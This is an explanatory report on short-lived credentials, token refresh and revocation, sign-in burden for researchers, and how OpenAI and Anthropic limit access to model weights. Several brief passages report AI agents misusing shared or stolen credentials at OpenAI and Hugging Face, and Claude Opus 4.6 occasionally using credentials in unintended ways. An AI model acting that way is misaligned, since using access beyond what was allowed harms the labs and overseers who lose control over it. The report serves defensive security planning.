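People dislike signing in every hour, so many systems also give them a refresh token. A thief who copies that token can get new access tokens without prompting the user, according to *Steal Application Access Token* (2019), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

Many researchers use GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, to fetch and publish code. In October 2026, GitHub added expiring access tokens to it as an optional preview. These tokens last eight hours, so a copy stolen at a random moment works for about four hours on average. GitHub (2026) had offered the same arrangement to other applications in August, with a refresh token valid for six months. Each use of the refresh token returns a new access token and a new refresh token.

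GitHub (2020) introduced short-lived access tokens paired with longer-lived refresh tokens for some applications. Its sample response gives lifetimes of 28,800 seconds (eight hours) for the access token and 15,811,200 seconds (183 days) for the refresh token, so the refresh token lasts 549 times as long.

Suzuki (2026) points out in *GitHub CLI's New Expiring Tokens Still Leave Your Refresh Token Exposed* that a refresh token expires only after six months without use. A thief who keeps exchanging it can therefore keep access indefinitely. `gh` stores the token in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for passwords, but when Suzuki tested this on a Mac, a single command returned both tokens without asking for confirmation.

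Suzuki develops a competing tool, but he cites GitHub's own documentation for the weakness. His tool encrypts the refresh token with a key derived from a passphrase and gives other programs only access tokens. Malware on the laptop can still request an access token while the tool is unlocked, but it can't easily steal the refresh token and use it after someone has cleaned the laptop.

The harm a thief can do also depends on the access token's permissions. Suzuki notes that a `gh` token works for every repository its owner can use, and that nobody can make it read-only. With that access, eight hours gives a thief plenty of time to copy a laboratory's private code or add something malicious to it.

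A service can reduce the danger by cancelling the old refresh token at each exchange, which is called rotation. The thief's copy then stops working once the researcher's program renews. If the thief renews first, the researcher's program fails at its next renewal and she has to sign in again. A well-designed service treats the second use of an old refresh token as a sign of theft and cancels the whole series of tokens. But if the researcher's laptop is off while she is on holiday, no second use occurs and the thief can continue undetected.

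Without rotation, the thief and the legitimate user can both use the same refresh token. ThreatCluster's *Threat Actors Exploit AWS Cognito Refresh Tokens for Persistent Access* summarizes an April 2026 AWS warning about attackers using refresh tokens this way in Cognito, Amazon's sign-in service for applications. Cognito refresh tokens can last up to ten years, so an administrator who sets one-hour access tokens should also check the refresh token's lifetime.

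### Binding a credential to a key

IDPro, a professional body for digital identity, distinguishes bearer tokens from client-bound tokens, which work only for one program. One common method works like this:

1. The program makes a key pair and sends the public key when it requests a token.
2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of that public key in the token.
3. With each request, the program sends the token and a short statement signed with the private key. The statement names the address and time of the request.
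4. The service checks the statement's signature and compares the key with the fingerprint.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't make the signature, so they can't use the token even before it expires. Another method ties the token to an encrypted connection. The program presents a certificate when it connects, and the service accepts the token only over a connection opened with that certificate's private key.

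SSH certificates are already bound to a private key, but on most laptops that key is a file in the same folder as the certificate, so a thief who copies one can usually copy the other. Binding a token to a key stored beside it has the same weakness.

A hardware key, which is either a security chip in the computer or a small device that plugs into it, signs without releasing the private key, so a thief who copies the laptop's entire disk gets nothing that works elsewhere. Malware running on the laptop can still use the hardware key to sign, or send its own traffic through the laptop. Some devices require a touch for each signature, which limits malware to signing when the user expects to touch the device.

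| Type of credential | If a thief copies only the credential | If a thief copies every file | If malware stays on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Works anywhere until it expires | Works anywhere until it expires | Can copy each new token |
| Credential bound to a key in a file | Useless | Works anywhere until it expires | Can copy each new pair |
| Credential bound to a hardware key | Useless | Useless | Can use it through the machine, but not take it away |
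| Credential bound to a hardware key that needs a touch | Useless | Useless | Needs the user to touch the device |

The browser is also a weak spot, because it keeps a cookie proving that a researcher has signed in to her identity provider. A thief who copies the cookie might be able to request a new SSH certificate without her password or second factor. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) describes an emerging remedy called device-bound session credentials, which tie the browser session to a key in the device's secure hardware so that the session can't move to another computer.

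Training jobs run unattended, so they can't use a device that needs a touch. A security chip in each compute node could hold the key instead. An intruder with root on the node could still use the key there, but would lose access when staff disconnected that node. The storage service also has to check that each credential is used with the key it is bound to, because the chip adds no protection if the service accepts ordinary bearer tokens.

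Restricting where a credential works needs no extra hardware. MITRE ATT&CK's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* suggests blocking cloud credentials when they are used from outside an expected network. That suits a training job because its nodes stay in one place. Hugging Face promised stricter checks of this kind after the July intrusion, though they would not stop an intruder who is already inside its network.

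Few organizations seem to use conditional access policies for workload identities, which are Microsoft's rules about the circumstances in which a program may sign in. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026), neither organization in CISA's tests had these policies, and CISA's red team has never seen anyone use them during its assessments.

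### Expiry compared with fast revocation

Expiry would hardly be necessary if every stolen credential could be cancelled at once, but someone has to discover the theft first. Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes a standard under which every leaked credential would be cancelled or being cancelled within 60 seconds of its discovery. This would have removed the 48-hour delay in the case of CISA's exposed keys, but it would not have helped during the months before anyone found them.

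Revocation is also hard for many tokens. A stateful token is a reference that the service looks up in the issuer's records at every use, so the issuer can cancel it immediately, but every request depends on those records being available. A stateless token contains everything the service needs to check it, including a signature. Checking it is faster and works even when the issuer is down, but the service doesn't learn if the issuer has cancelled the token.

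AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, written for research infrastructures, treats tokens that services check offline as impossible to revoke in practice. It therefore relies on expiry instead and recommends a default lifetime of one hour for these tokens.

Administrators can combine short lifetimes with revocation. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) explains that access tokens for Microsoft's office services last an hour by default and can't be revoked. Staff revoke the refresh token instead, and the thief loses access when the current access token expires, at most an hour later by default. The service doesn't have to check every request against a list of revoked tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend much the same combination. They also mention draft standards for publishing lists of revoked tokens and for warning connected services that an account has been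 compromised.

Revocation can fail without anyone noticing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-9802* describes a flaw in Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity provider, that let revoked refresh tokens work again after the server restarted. An application may also keep a session open after the identity provider has disabled the user. Similarly, an SSH server that misses an update to its revocation list can keep accepting revoked credentials.

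Wes therefore advises measuring the time from the revocation command to the last request that a service accepts, not just recording that the command succeeded. Two members of staff can do this with little effort. One logs in with a test account, starts a transfer and submits a job. The other then cancels the account's credentials, and they record what keeps working and for how long. They should repeat the test after restarting the identity provider.

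Expiry works even if nobody discovers the theft, and it requires no message to the servers, only a correct clock on each one. Revocation can take effect sooner and can stop a refresh token that would otherwise last for months. A cluster needs both, but it depends more on expiry when its detection is poor.

### The US guidance of September 2026

The most detailed recent official advice is about tokens. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published it with CISA on 15 September, finalizing a draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid. The guidance is voluntary and meant for federal agencies and cloud providers, but Galluzzo said that anyone who uses tokens could learn from it (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*).

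Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, lists the main recommendations:

- Access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones.
- Every token must name its audience, and services must reject any that don't.
- Nobody should ever write tokens to logs.
- Organizations should replace signing keys at least every 90 days for high-impact systems and within a year for others.
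- For systems of moderate impact and above, signing keys must be in hardware-backed or isolated storage, not permanently on the machines that use them.

The one-hour figure is a compromise. The draft described a single threshold as very hard to set, and called for customers to be able to adjust it based on the risk and on other protections such as revocation. It also allowed refresh tokens to last longer than access tokens. It said that a person's refresh tokens should not outlast the period after which that person has to sign in again. For programs' refresh tokens, it recommended additional measures such as device registration and detection of stolen tokens.

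The exposure model suggests that the rules for signing keys matter more than the one-hour limit. If a cluster replaces its signing keys every 90 days, a key copied at a random moment works for another 45 days on average, and the thief can forge new tokens throughout that time. At OpenAI, agents used a stolen signing key six days after the theft. Under a 90-day schedule, such a key would still have worked after six days 93% of the time. Storing the key in hardware prevents the copying.

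The NIST and CISA report responds to such thefts. In one of the two incidents behind it, Mascellino writes, foreign attackers obtained a consumer signing key that had been exposed by mistake. They used it to forge tokens, which government systems wrongly accepted, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

The guidance also covers the signed tokens that AI agents use, but defers the wider question of what agents are allowed to do. Its one-hour limit applies to tokens and doesn't imply that 12 hours is too long for an SSH certificate, which is useless without its private key.

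### Which thefts does expiry stop?

The table applies the model to common kinds of theft. It assumes 12-hour SSH certificates, each with a new key pair, and one-hour tokens for programs. It also assumes that servers no longer accept static keys.

| What the thief does | Effect of expiry | What would help more, or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a week-old token or certificate in a log, backup or public dataset | Defeats it | Keeping credentials out of such places |
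| Copies a laptop's SSH files and tries them three hours later | Slows it: the certificate still works up to 75% of the time | A hardware key |
| Copies a job's token and tries it three hours later | Defeats it | Accepting the token only from the cluster's network |
| Leaves malware on a laptop or node | Slows it: access ends within 12 hours of a complete clean-up | Finding the malware; a hardware key that needs a touch |
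| Copies a refresh token | Leaves it untouched for as long as the refresh token works | Rotation, then revocation |
| Copies a terabyte of weights over a fast connection | Leaves it untouched | Narrow permissions and a limit on outgoing speed |
| Opens an SSH session and stays connected | Leaves it untouched | A limit on session length |
| Creates a new account or static key | Leaves it untouched | Restricting who can create credentials |
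| Steals a signing key | Leaves it untouched | Keeping the key in hardware |

How much a cluster gains from shorter lifetimes depends on how often each of these happens and how long thieves wait before trying a stolen key. Administrators can collect some evidence on this delay with decoys, fake keys that give no access but raise an alarm when anyone tries them. If someone tries a decoy within a minute of its appearing in a public repository, even a five-minute lifetime would usually be too long to protect a real key leaked there. If most attempts come days later, a 12-hour lifetime would stop nearly all of them.

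## How much work do expiring credentials add for researchers?

A researcher who signs in once a day for a 12-hour certificate spends about two hours a year doing so. She loses far more time if she has to sign in every hour, because most of those sign-ins interrupt her work. A script that fails overnight because nobody is there to sign in can delay an experiment by most of a day. None of the studies described here measured researchers at AI labs, and the best figures come from university users and government staff.

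### Which tasks stop when a certificate expires

A task usually keeps running after its certificate expires unless it has to open a new connection. The table assumes 12-hour certificates that the user renews by signing in through a browser.

| Task | What happens at expiry | Does it need a person at a browser? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files on the cluster from a laptop | The editor works until the laptop sleeps or the network drops, then can't reconnect | Yes, to reconnect |
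| Synchronising files with `rsync` | A copy in progress finishes; the next one fails | Yes, before the next copy |
| A script on the laptop that submits jobs overnight | Its first connection after expiry fails | Yes, so it waits until morning |
| Working on several clusters | Each centre's certificate expires separately | Yes, usually once per centre |
| A terminal session left open | It continues until the connection drops or the site ends it | Only to reconnect |
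| A job already with the scheduler | It runs as normal | No, though it needs its own access to cloud storage |

Remote editors open many connections. According to MIT ORCD's *Using SSH ControlChannel to Streamline Two-Factor SSH*, Visual Studio Code opens separate ones for its file list, terminal and other tools. On a cluster that requires a second factor for every connection, this can cause a "storm" of prompts, and the editor may fail to connect. In *compute canada 2fa*, alifara, a user of Canada's research clusters, describes a remote-editing tool for Emacs that stops with an error when it reaches the prompt. File transfers with `scp` and `sftp` can also trigger prompts, according to Princeton University Computer Science.

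A certificate avoids these repeated prompts because every connection can use it until it expires. NERSC offered its certificate service for this purpose, and its *NUG MFA Presentation* (2018) told users that typing a code every time doesn't suit scripts. Certificates therefore reduce the work if a cluster used to ask for a code at each connection, but add work if it used to accept static keys.

Expiry can also be confusing. At NERSC, a user who tries to log in with an expired SSH key sees only a prompt for a password and a code, with no message that the key has expired. A person can work out what happened, but a script may hang waiting for input.

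A researcher with time on Isambard-AI, CSCS and NERSC needs three different programs to get her certificates, and has to sign in three times on any day she uses all three. A script that gathers results from all of them works only while all three certificates are valid.

Sites have different rules about sessions that users leave open. Programs such as `tmux` and `screen` keep a shell running on the login node after the user's laptop disconnects, and the University of Iowa's *Tips for Reducing the Number of Duo Two-Factor Logins* recommends `screen` for this reason. Isambard-AI does not allow users to leave sessions running after they disconnect. BriCS also assigns login nodes there at random, so a user might not be able to find an old session again. Users may still run `tmux` and Visual Studio Code while they are connected, but long-running work must go through the scheduler.

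### The time spent signing in

Suppose a sign-in takes 30 seconds and a researcher works 220 days a year:

1 sign-in a day × 30 seconds × 220 days = 6,600 seconds, or 1.8 hours

8 sign-ins a day × 30 seconds × 220 days = 52,800 seconds, or 14.7 hours

The first line is for a 12-hour certificate, and the second is for a one-hour certificate that the researcher renews by hand throughout an eight-hour day. On a cluster with 400 users, one sign-in a day takes about five months of one person's working time each year, and eight a day take the time of more than three full-time staff.

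Thirty seconds per sign-in is a reasonable guess, and perhaps a generous one. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed nine months of login records from 2,559 users of a Linux cluster at the University of California, Irvine. After entering a password, these users approved a request in the Duo app on their phones, which took 7.8 seconds on average, excluding the slowest 5%. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014), a study of US government staff, calculated that typing a user name and a password that met the rules took about 10 seconds. That leaves about 12 seconds to run the sign-in program and wait for web pages to load.

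At Irvine, 4.35% of sign-in attempts with a correct password failed at the second step, mostly because the request timed out. At that rate, a researcher who signs in once a day would have about 10 failures a year, and one who signs in eight times a day would have 77.

### Interruptions and failed nights

The first sign-in of the day interrupts little because the researcher has just sat down, but later ones can come while she is tracing a bug or comparing two runs. One employee in the government study went to get a security token from her bag, met a colleague in the hallway, and came back remembering less clearly the message she had meant to send. Sasse and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that switching tasks can reduce concentration for 20 to 30 minutes, but they didn't measure this themselves.

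Even a much smaller loss of time would exceed the time spent signing in. The last column of the table adds an assumed two minutes for getting back to work after every sign-in except the first.

| Sign-ins a day | Example | Signing in, per year | Getting back to work, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One 12-hour certificate | 1.8 hours | None |
| 3 | Three clusters, each when needed | 5.5 hours | 14.7 hours |
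| 8 | One-hour certificates, renewed by hand | 14.7 hours | 51.3 hours |

On these assumptions, going from one sign-in a day to eight raises the total from about 2 hours a year to 66, or 36 times as much. The two minutes lost per interruption are a guess, but interruptions take more time than signing in does if each loses more than about 35 seconds.

Expiring credentials can also delay overnight work. A researcher who gets a 12-hour certificate at 09:00 can't use it after 21:00. If a script on her laptop tries to collect results and submit the next experiment at 02:00, it fails, and the experiment is delayed seven hours until she arrives at 09:00 and finds out. If this happens once a month, the delays add up to 84 hours a year. They aren't comparable with working hours, because she isn't working during them, but a delay the week before a conference deadline may matter more to her than a year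 of sign-ins. None of the studies here counted such failures.

### What studies of sign-in have found

People's annoyance has little to do with how many seconds they spend. Most of the 57 Irvine users whom Prapty and Tsudik surveyed found Duo easy to use but annoying. Those who agreed most strongly that it was annoying took an average of 7.3 seconds to approve a request, slightly less than the 8.0 seconds of those who disagreed most strongly. Duo scored 70 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, which counts as good. The survey may not represent everyone, since 800 people were invited and few took part. Most users of the cluster were undergraduates, and the 200 graduate students, who are probably closer to AI researchers, took longer to approve a request, at 8.6 seconds.

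Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020) studied far more people in *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*. They combined over 37 million login records from the University of Illinois and the University of California, Berkeley, with timings from other studies. They estimated that users spent an average of about 23 minutes a year on the second factor at Illinois and 16 at Berkeley, though most spent only about ten. Many of these users logged in only every few days, so a researcher who uses a cluster daily would spend more.

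More than one in twenty attempts failed in that study as well. Most people recovered in about a minute, but for 20% of users, the next successful login usually came hours or days later. Some of them may have had no urgent reason to try again, but a researcher who has left her phone at home does. Of the 25 Irvine respondents who had ever failed to sign in, 16 gave a missing phone as the reason.

The government study best reflects a researcher's working day, because at least 16 of its 23 participants were researchers. For 24 hours, participants kept a diary of every sign-in, including passwords and screen locks. They recorded 528, or about 23 each, and had problems with 9.1% of them. Several were surprised by how few sign-ins they had recorded. Participants had also changed how they worked, with some saving up tasks so that they could sign in once for all of them. Others refused a work laptop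 or stopped logging in from home in the evening, which kept colleagues waiting for replies.

One explanation is that people have limited effort to give to security. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security rules. They found that employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and the company, and argued that managers should treat employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget. SoS-VO's slides on the idea, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, add that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable burden, and that it builds up across tasks. A daily sign-in might be acceptable on its own but too much for someone who already struggles with passwords, disk encryption and a VPN.

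Seventeen interviews can't show how many sign-ins a day are too many. *Comply or die is dead*, a larger interview study of 126 employees, also found that people broke rules they felt conflicted with productive work, but it doesn't give a limit for sign-ins either.

Supercomputing centres have mostly published accounts of their own projects. *Securing HPC* (2017) describes how one centre introduced a second factor in phases for more than 10,000 users. In *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (2019), Prout, Arcand and colleagues let users of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's systems sign in with their existing university or government agency accounts, and reported "only positive feedback". That is encouraging, but their change removed a password, whereas replacing static keys with expiring credentials adds a step. Volunteered feedback can also miss people who use the cluster less without complaining.

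### Workarounds, and how to block them

A researcher whose overnight script keeps failing because her credentials expire may add a static key to her `authorized_keys` file. The script then runs every night, but anyone who steals the key can also log in. Administrators can set servers to ignore these files, but they have to do so on every machine that accepts SSH. If the machines share home directories, a single transfer server they overlooked will accept every key users have added.

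A researcher might copy her private key and certificate to a server in her laboratory, or send a token to a colleague who is waiting for an account. Administrators can limit certificates to certain network addresses and search the logs for a certificate being used from two places at once. A hardware key prevents the private key from being copied, but a script can't use a hardware key that someone has to touch.

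Groups also share accounts, often because several people need to manage the same jobs. NERSC makes this safer by letting each member sign in with their own password and code to get a temporary key for the group's account, so nobody has to share a password.

Some people try to stop their sessions from timing out. In the government study, employees moved the mouse to keep their screens from locking and joked about installing software to do it. On a cluster, a user could leave a program running that keeps a connection open to her laptop. A limit on total session length prevents this if the server also ends all of her processes when the session closes. Ending them would also kill a file copy she had deliberately left running on the login node, so the cluster needs another place to run long copies.

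Some users generate their one-time codes on a laptop instead of a phone. For users without a smartphone, NERSC lists password managers that can do this. But if a user also keeps her password in the same program, a thief who gets into it has both factors. Administrators can't tell from the login whether a user has done this. They can require hardware keys instead, at the cost of buying and replacing them.

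Several centres teach users to sign in once and have OpenSSH run new sessions through the connection that is already open. *Streamlining two-factor authentication with ssh*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), explains how to set this up for users of the centre's supercomputers. After the user closes her last session, the connection stays open for five minutes in MIT's sample settings, ten minutes in Caltech's *Reusing your SSH login* and eight hours in the University of Florida's *ssh multiplexing*.

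If a connection stays open for eight hours after its last session closes, it can extend access well past the expiry of a 12-hour certificate. A user who closes her last session just before the certificate expires could open another much later that night without signing in, and so could malware on her laptop. An administrator can prevent this by setting `MaxSessions 1` on the server, which allows only one session per connection. This would bring back the repeated prompts on a cluster that asks for a code at every connection, but it adds little work for users with certificates, because each new connection can present the same certificate.

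If a site blocks static keys and offers no other way to run nightly transfers, researchers will look for a less visible method or stop doing the transfers. A service account for scripts, like the one at CSCS, gives them an approved way to continue.

### Does signing in more often make anyone safer?

Critics of frequent sign-in argue that it adds little protection, because malware on a laptop can steal each new certificate.

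They also argue that it trains people to approve requests without thinking. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger a request on the owner's phone and hope she approves it out of habit. The Irvine records are consistent with this worry. Users had almost 44,000 chances to approve or refuse a request after a correct password, and the logs contain only 42 refusals, about one in a thousand. Nearly all the requests were presumably genuine, so users got very little practice at refusing. Prapty and Tsudik didn't send false requests, so they couldn't measure how many people would have approved one.

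The app can reduce this danger by asking the user to type a number shown on the sign-in page, which she won't have if somebody else started the login. A hardware security key also prevents a fake sign-in page from getting anything useful, because the browser checks the website's address before the key responds. In the timings that Reynolds and colleagues used, a security key was also faster than a phone approval, taking 9.7 seconds instead of 11.8.

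UF Research Computing's *Authentication With MFA* reports that the University of Florida has had 99.7% fewer compromised accounts since it began using a second factor. The university may have made other changes over the same period, and the figure covers accounts in general, not just those on its cluster. After the attacks of May 2020, *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (2020) named the lack of strong authentication and the careless handling of SSH keys as two central weaknesses at supercomputing sites. Both findings are good reasons to require a second factor, but neither shows that people should use it every hour, and Florida itself teaches users to keep a connection open for eight hours.

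The critics are right about malware on the laptop, but a shorter lifetime helps against a thief who copies a certificate and tries to use it hours later. Because this benefit comes from the expiry and not from typing a password, supporters of short lifetimes reply that software can renew the certificate silently.

### What silent renewal gives up

The Karlsruhe tools use a helper program called oidc-agent. Once the researcher has signed in through a browser and unlocked the program, it can use its refresh token to obtain new access tokens even when she is away from the computer, according to Gudu and colleagues. If her certificate has expired, her next `ssh` command fetches another, so a script on her laptop could log in at 02:00.

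She has to use the browser again only when the refresh token expires, which can take from 24 hours to a year. The table compares those two lifetimes with renewal by hand, on the assumption that using a refresh token doesn't extend its life.

| Arrangement | Sign-ins a year | Time spent | A copied certificate and its key work for at most | Longest time between a sign-in and a login that relies on it |
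|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour certificates, renewed by hand | 1,760 | 14.7 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12-hour certificates, renewed by hand | 220 | 1.8 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| One-hour certificates, renewed silently with a 24-hour refresh token | 220 | 1.8 hours | 1 hour | 25 hours |
| One-hour certificates, renewed silently with a one-year refresh token | 1 | 30 seconds | 1 hour | A year and an hour |

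With silent renewal, the researcher no longer has to prove regularly that she is present. If a refresh token lasts a year, a login in November may rely on a second factor she used in January. Malware on her laptop can also request new certificates from the unlocked program at any hour. oidc-agent can make its tokens available on a remote machine over SSH, much like SSH agent forwarding. If she turns this on, an intruder who controls that machine may be able to request tokens while she is connected.

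Some protection remains, because the certificate authority still checks at each renewal whether she may use the cluster.

The 24-hour version looks better than 12-hour certificates that people renew by hand, because it takes the same effort and a copied certificate expires much sooner. The one-year version saves less than two additional hours per year and gives up nearly all later proof of presence, which is not worth it for an account that can reach valuable model weights. The cluster may not control the choice, because a researcher's university often runs the identity provider. But OpenID Connect has an optional field for the time of the last sign-in. If the provider fills it in, the certificate authority can refuse to issue a certificate when the last sign-in was too long ago.

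### Designs that cut the work

Automatic setup removes steps that people forget. The Karlsruhe tools need one command for each new cluster, and plain `ssh` then fetches certificates automatically. With Clifton, the program for Isambard-AI, a researcher has to update her SSH settings only when she joins another project, but she still has to remember to sign in every day.

Researchers who connect through a browser don't have to install anything either. The Karlsruhe group's terminal works this way, although somebody has to run the service. Lincoln Laboratory's web portal also lets users reach their files and submit jobs. Browser access suits newcomers and people on borrowed computers, but it doesn't help someone whose editor and `rsync` scripts run on her own laptop.

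The portal also made work for staff. Only about a third of the identity providers in the US academic federation automatically passed on the details that Lincoln Laboratory needed to recognise a user. For the others, staff had to contact each institution when its first user applied. This never took more than a few days, and later users from the same institution could sign in without this step.

Sharing one sign-in across services can save researchers more work than making each sign-in last longer. Reynolds and colleagues compared Illinois, which required a second factor at every login, with Berkeley, which could remember a device for 30 days. People at the two universities used the second factor about equally often, because Berkeley's users had to log in again for separate services and after short web sessions expired. In the study's simulations, each extension of the 30-day period saved less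 than the one before. A researcher who uses three clusters would save two sign-ins a day if all three accepted the same one. Lengthening each certificate from 12 hours to 24 might save none, because she would still need to renew all three each morning.

Some sites already let one sign-in cover some later ones. At NERSC, a user who logs in through her home institution may not have to sign in again if she did so recently. Princeton University's *Suppressing Duo* recommends connecting to the university's VPN first, so that a researcher has to approve only one Duo request per session, typically every few hours.

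Moving overnight scripts to the cluster is often the simplest way to keep them from failing when a certificate expires. Slurm can start one job when another finishes, so a laptop doesn't have to log in at 02:00 to start the next experiment. For scripts that have to run outside the cluster, a warning at 17:00 that the certificate will expire at 21:00 would give the researcher time to renew it before she goes home.

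Administrators can find out which scripts those are before they change anything. When Jefferson Lab (2022), a US physics laboratory, was considering a second factor that would end logins with SSH keys, it asked researchers who relied on keys what they used them for and how badly the change would affect them. It told them that the decision would depend partly on their answers.

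## What do AI labs and security standards say about short-lived access?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say staff get access to model weights only for a limited time and with a second person's approval, but they publish very few specific time limits. Anthropic gives the most specific figure, requiring users of privileged cloud accounts to sign in again every hour. In the documents described below, neither company says how long its researchers' SSH credentials or its training jobs' tokens last.

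NIST's sign-in guidelines set time limits in hours, while RAND's security levels are less specific and rank defences by the attackers they should stop. Private labs don't have to follow either unless a law or contract requires it.

### Expiring permissions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research supercomputers as of June that year. They ran Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and staff signed in through Microsoft's Entra ID. An internal service called AccessManager controlled what each person could access. Researchers needed more than one approval to open the storage that held model weights, and their permission expired after a set period unless someone renewed it. OpenAI did not say how long that period was.

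An expiring permission is different from a short-lived credential. Suppose the approvers let a researcher read a bucket of weights for seven days. Her cloud tokens might last an hour each, and her software would fetch new ones all week. On the eighth day she could still sign in and get a token, but it would no longer let her read the bucket.

Credential expiry stops someone who finds an old token, but not an intruder who can keep requesting new ones, as the agents inside Hugging Face did. If permission to use the bucket also expires, that intruder eventually loses access to it unless they can persuade the approvers to renew the permission. Permission expiry would also limit someone who stole a static key, although the key would still give them access to everything the researcher is permanently allowed to use.

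OpenAI still stored some secrets in key management services and limited which people and programs could read them. The company didn't say how many of these secrets were static. It also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to people requesting access, and humans checked the suggestions.

The company also allowed exceptions to its security rules when research needed them, with other protections to compensate. It did not say how many exceptions it allowed or whether they expire. An exception with no end date could leave a static key in use for years.

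OpenAI (2025) still cited this account the following February in an update on its voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI had warned from the start that the design would change, so the account is best read as a description of the design when it was published.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

After its agents misused a credential that many research workloads shared, OpenAI described how it is hardening its research clusters. The company assumes that an intruder may take over any single workload, service or machine.

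Most of the changes concern networks and isolation. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations, and it requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Separate firewalls are meant to prevent a compromised service from expanding its own network access. The company is also adding decoys and monitoring the use of identities and permissions across its research systems.

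The plan gives no credential lifetimes, though shorter ones would have done little to stop the agents.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds all the time. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly to harden its systems, and many other workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of changing permissions from those of isolation and monitoring, so these delays can't be used to estimate how much short-lived access alone would slow research.

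### Anthropic's path from plan to control

Anthropic's policy page still lists security plans from October 2024, which the company described as non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). One plan was to replace persistent, high-privilege access to model weights with temporary access that grants as few permissions as possible. To get this access, staff would have to use a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval.

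Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes time-limited access to model weights as a control already in use. The control is part of ASL-3, the measures Anthropic applies to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. An employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access then ends automatically, but Anthropic doesn't say after how long, so the limit could be one hour or 30 days.

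Anthropic gave a figure in its risk report of February 2026: privileged cloud identities have to re-authenticate every hour.

An hour can still be enough to copy a large model, but Anthropic lists other controls that make such a theft harder:

- Only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems that contain model weights.
- Sensitive resources reject requests from outside approved networks, even if the credential is valid.
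- Limits on outgoing data make it slower to copy the weights and easier to notice.

In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and expected it to take time to make them tight enough.

The hourly rule applies only to privileged cloud identities, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary researcher signs in. Anthropic also doesn't say what people have to do each hour, and touching a hardware key would interrupt them much less than signing in through a browser.

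ASL-3 isn't meant to stop state-sponsored attackers who target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Short-lived credentials would do little against those insiders, who can legitimately get new ones, or against an AI agent that misuses a valid session. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used credentials in ways the user hadn't intended.

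### Standing access and keys in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic says that, as a result, fewer people and programs have standing access to the systems where it keeps weights or customers' data, but it gives no count before or after. Some accounts therefore still had standing access in 2026, after the plan to end persistent access to weights and the ASL-3 report. The newer statement covers more systems, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic missed its earlier goal.

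Anthropic's internal services now also have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Workload identities could do this, but the company doesn't name the method or say how long the credentials last.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features. As at OpenAI, better credential control was only one part of the effort.

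Anthropic has asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep API keys outside the test environment. One way is to run a relay outside the sandbox that adds the key to each request. The model being tested can then call the API but can't read the key, post it on a message board or use it somewhere else. This is better protection than a short lifetime, because an agent in the sandbox could immediately use a key it can read, even if the key expires in five minutes.

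### Plans, job advertisements and audits

A company's description of a control it already uses is stronger evidence than a plan. In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it's unclear from the public text whether the list includes shorter credentials. By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security and was using them to test how much that security would reduce productivity. The results could help other labs, but Anthropic hasn't published figures.

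Job advertisements are even weaker evidence. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* describes building tools that automate tasks such as "provisioning or rotating credentials". This shows that OpenAI wants to invest in this work, but not which credentials it replaces automatically or how often. The frequency matters because a key that software replaces every 90 days is still static.

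Outside checks add some confidence. OpenAI had a security consultancy run a test attack on its research environment, and Anthropic had outside auditors review its early ASL-3 design, who suggested improvements. Neither company's account includes the findings. Both also cite SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether a company's own stated controls worked over a period, and ISO 27001 certification, which covers how it manages information security. A company can pass either one without meeting a fixed limit on credential lifetime.

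Legal disclosures may count for more than blog posts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists multi-factor sign-in, approval by several people, detailed logs and regular access reviews. Anthropic's framework, published under the same Californian law, also covers the protection of model weights. As enacted in 2025, the law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them redact details for reasons that include cybersecurity.

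### Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

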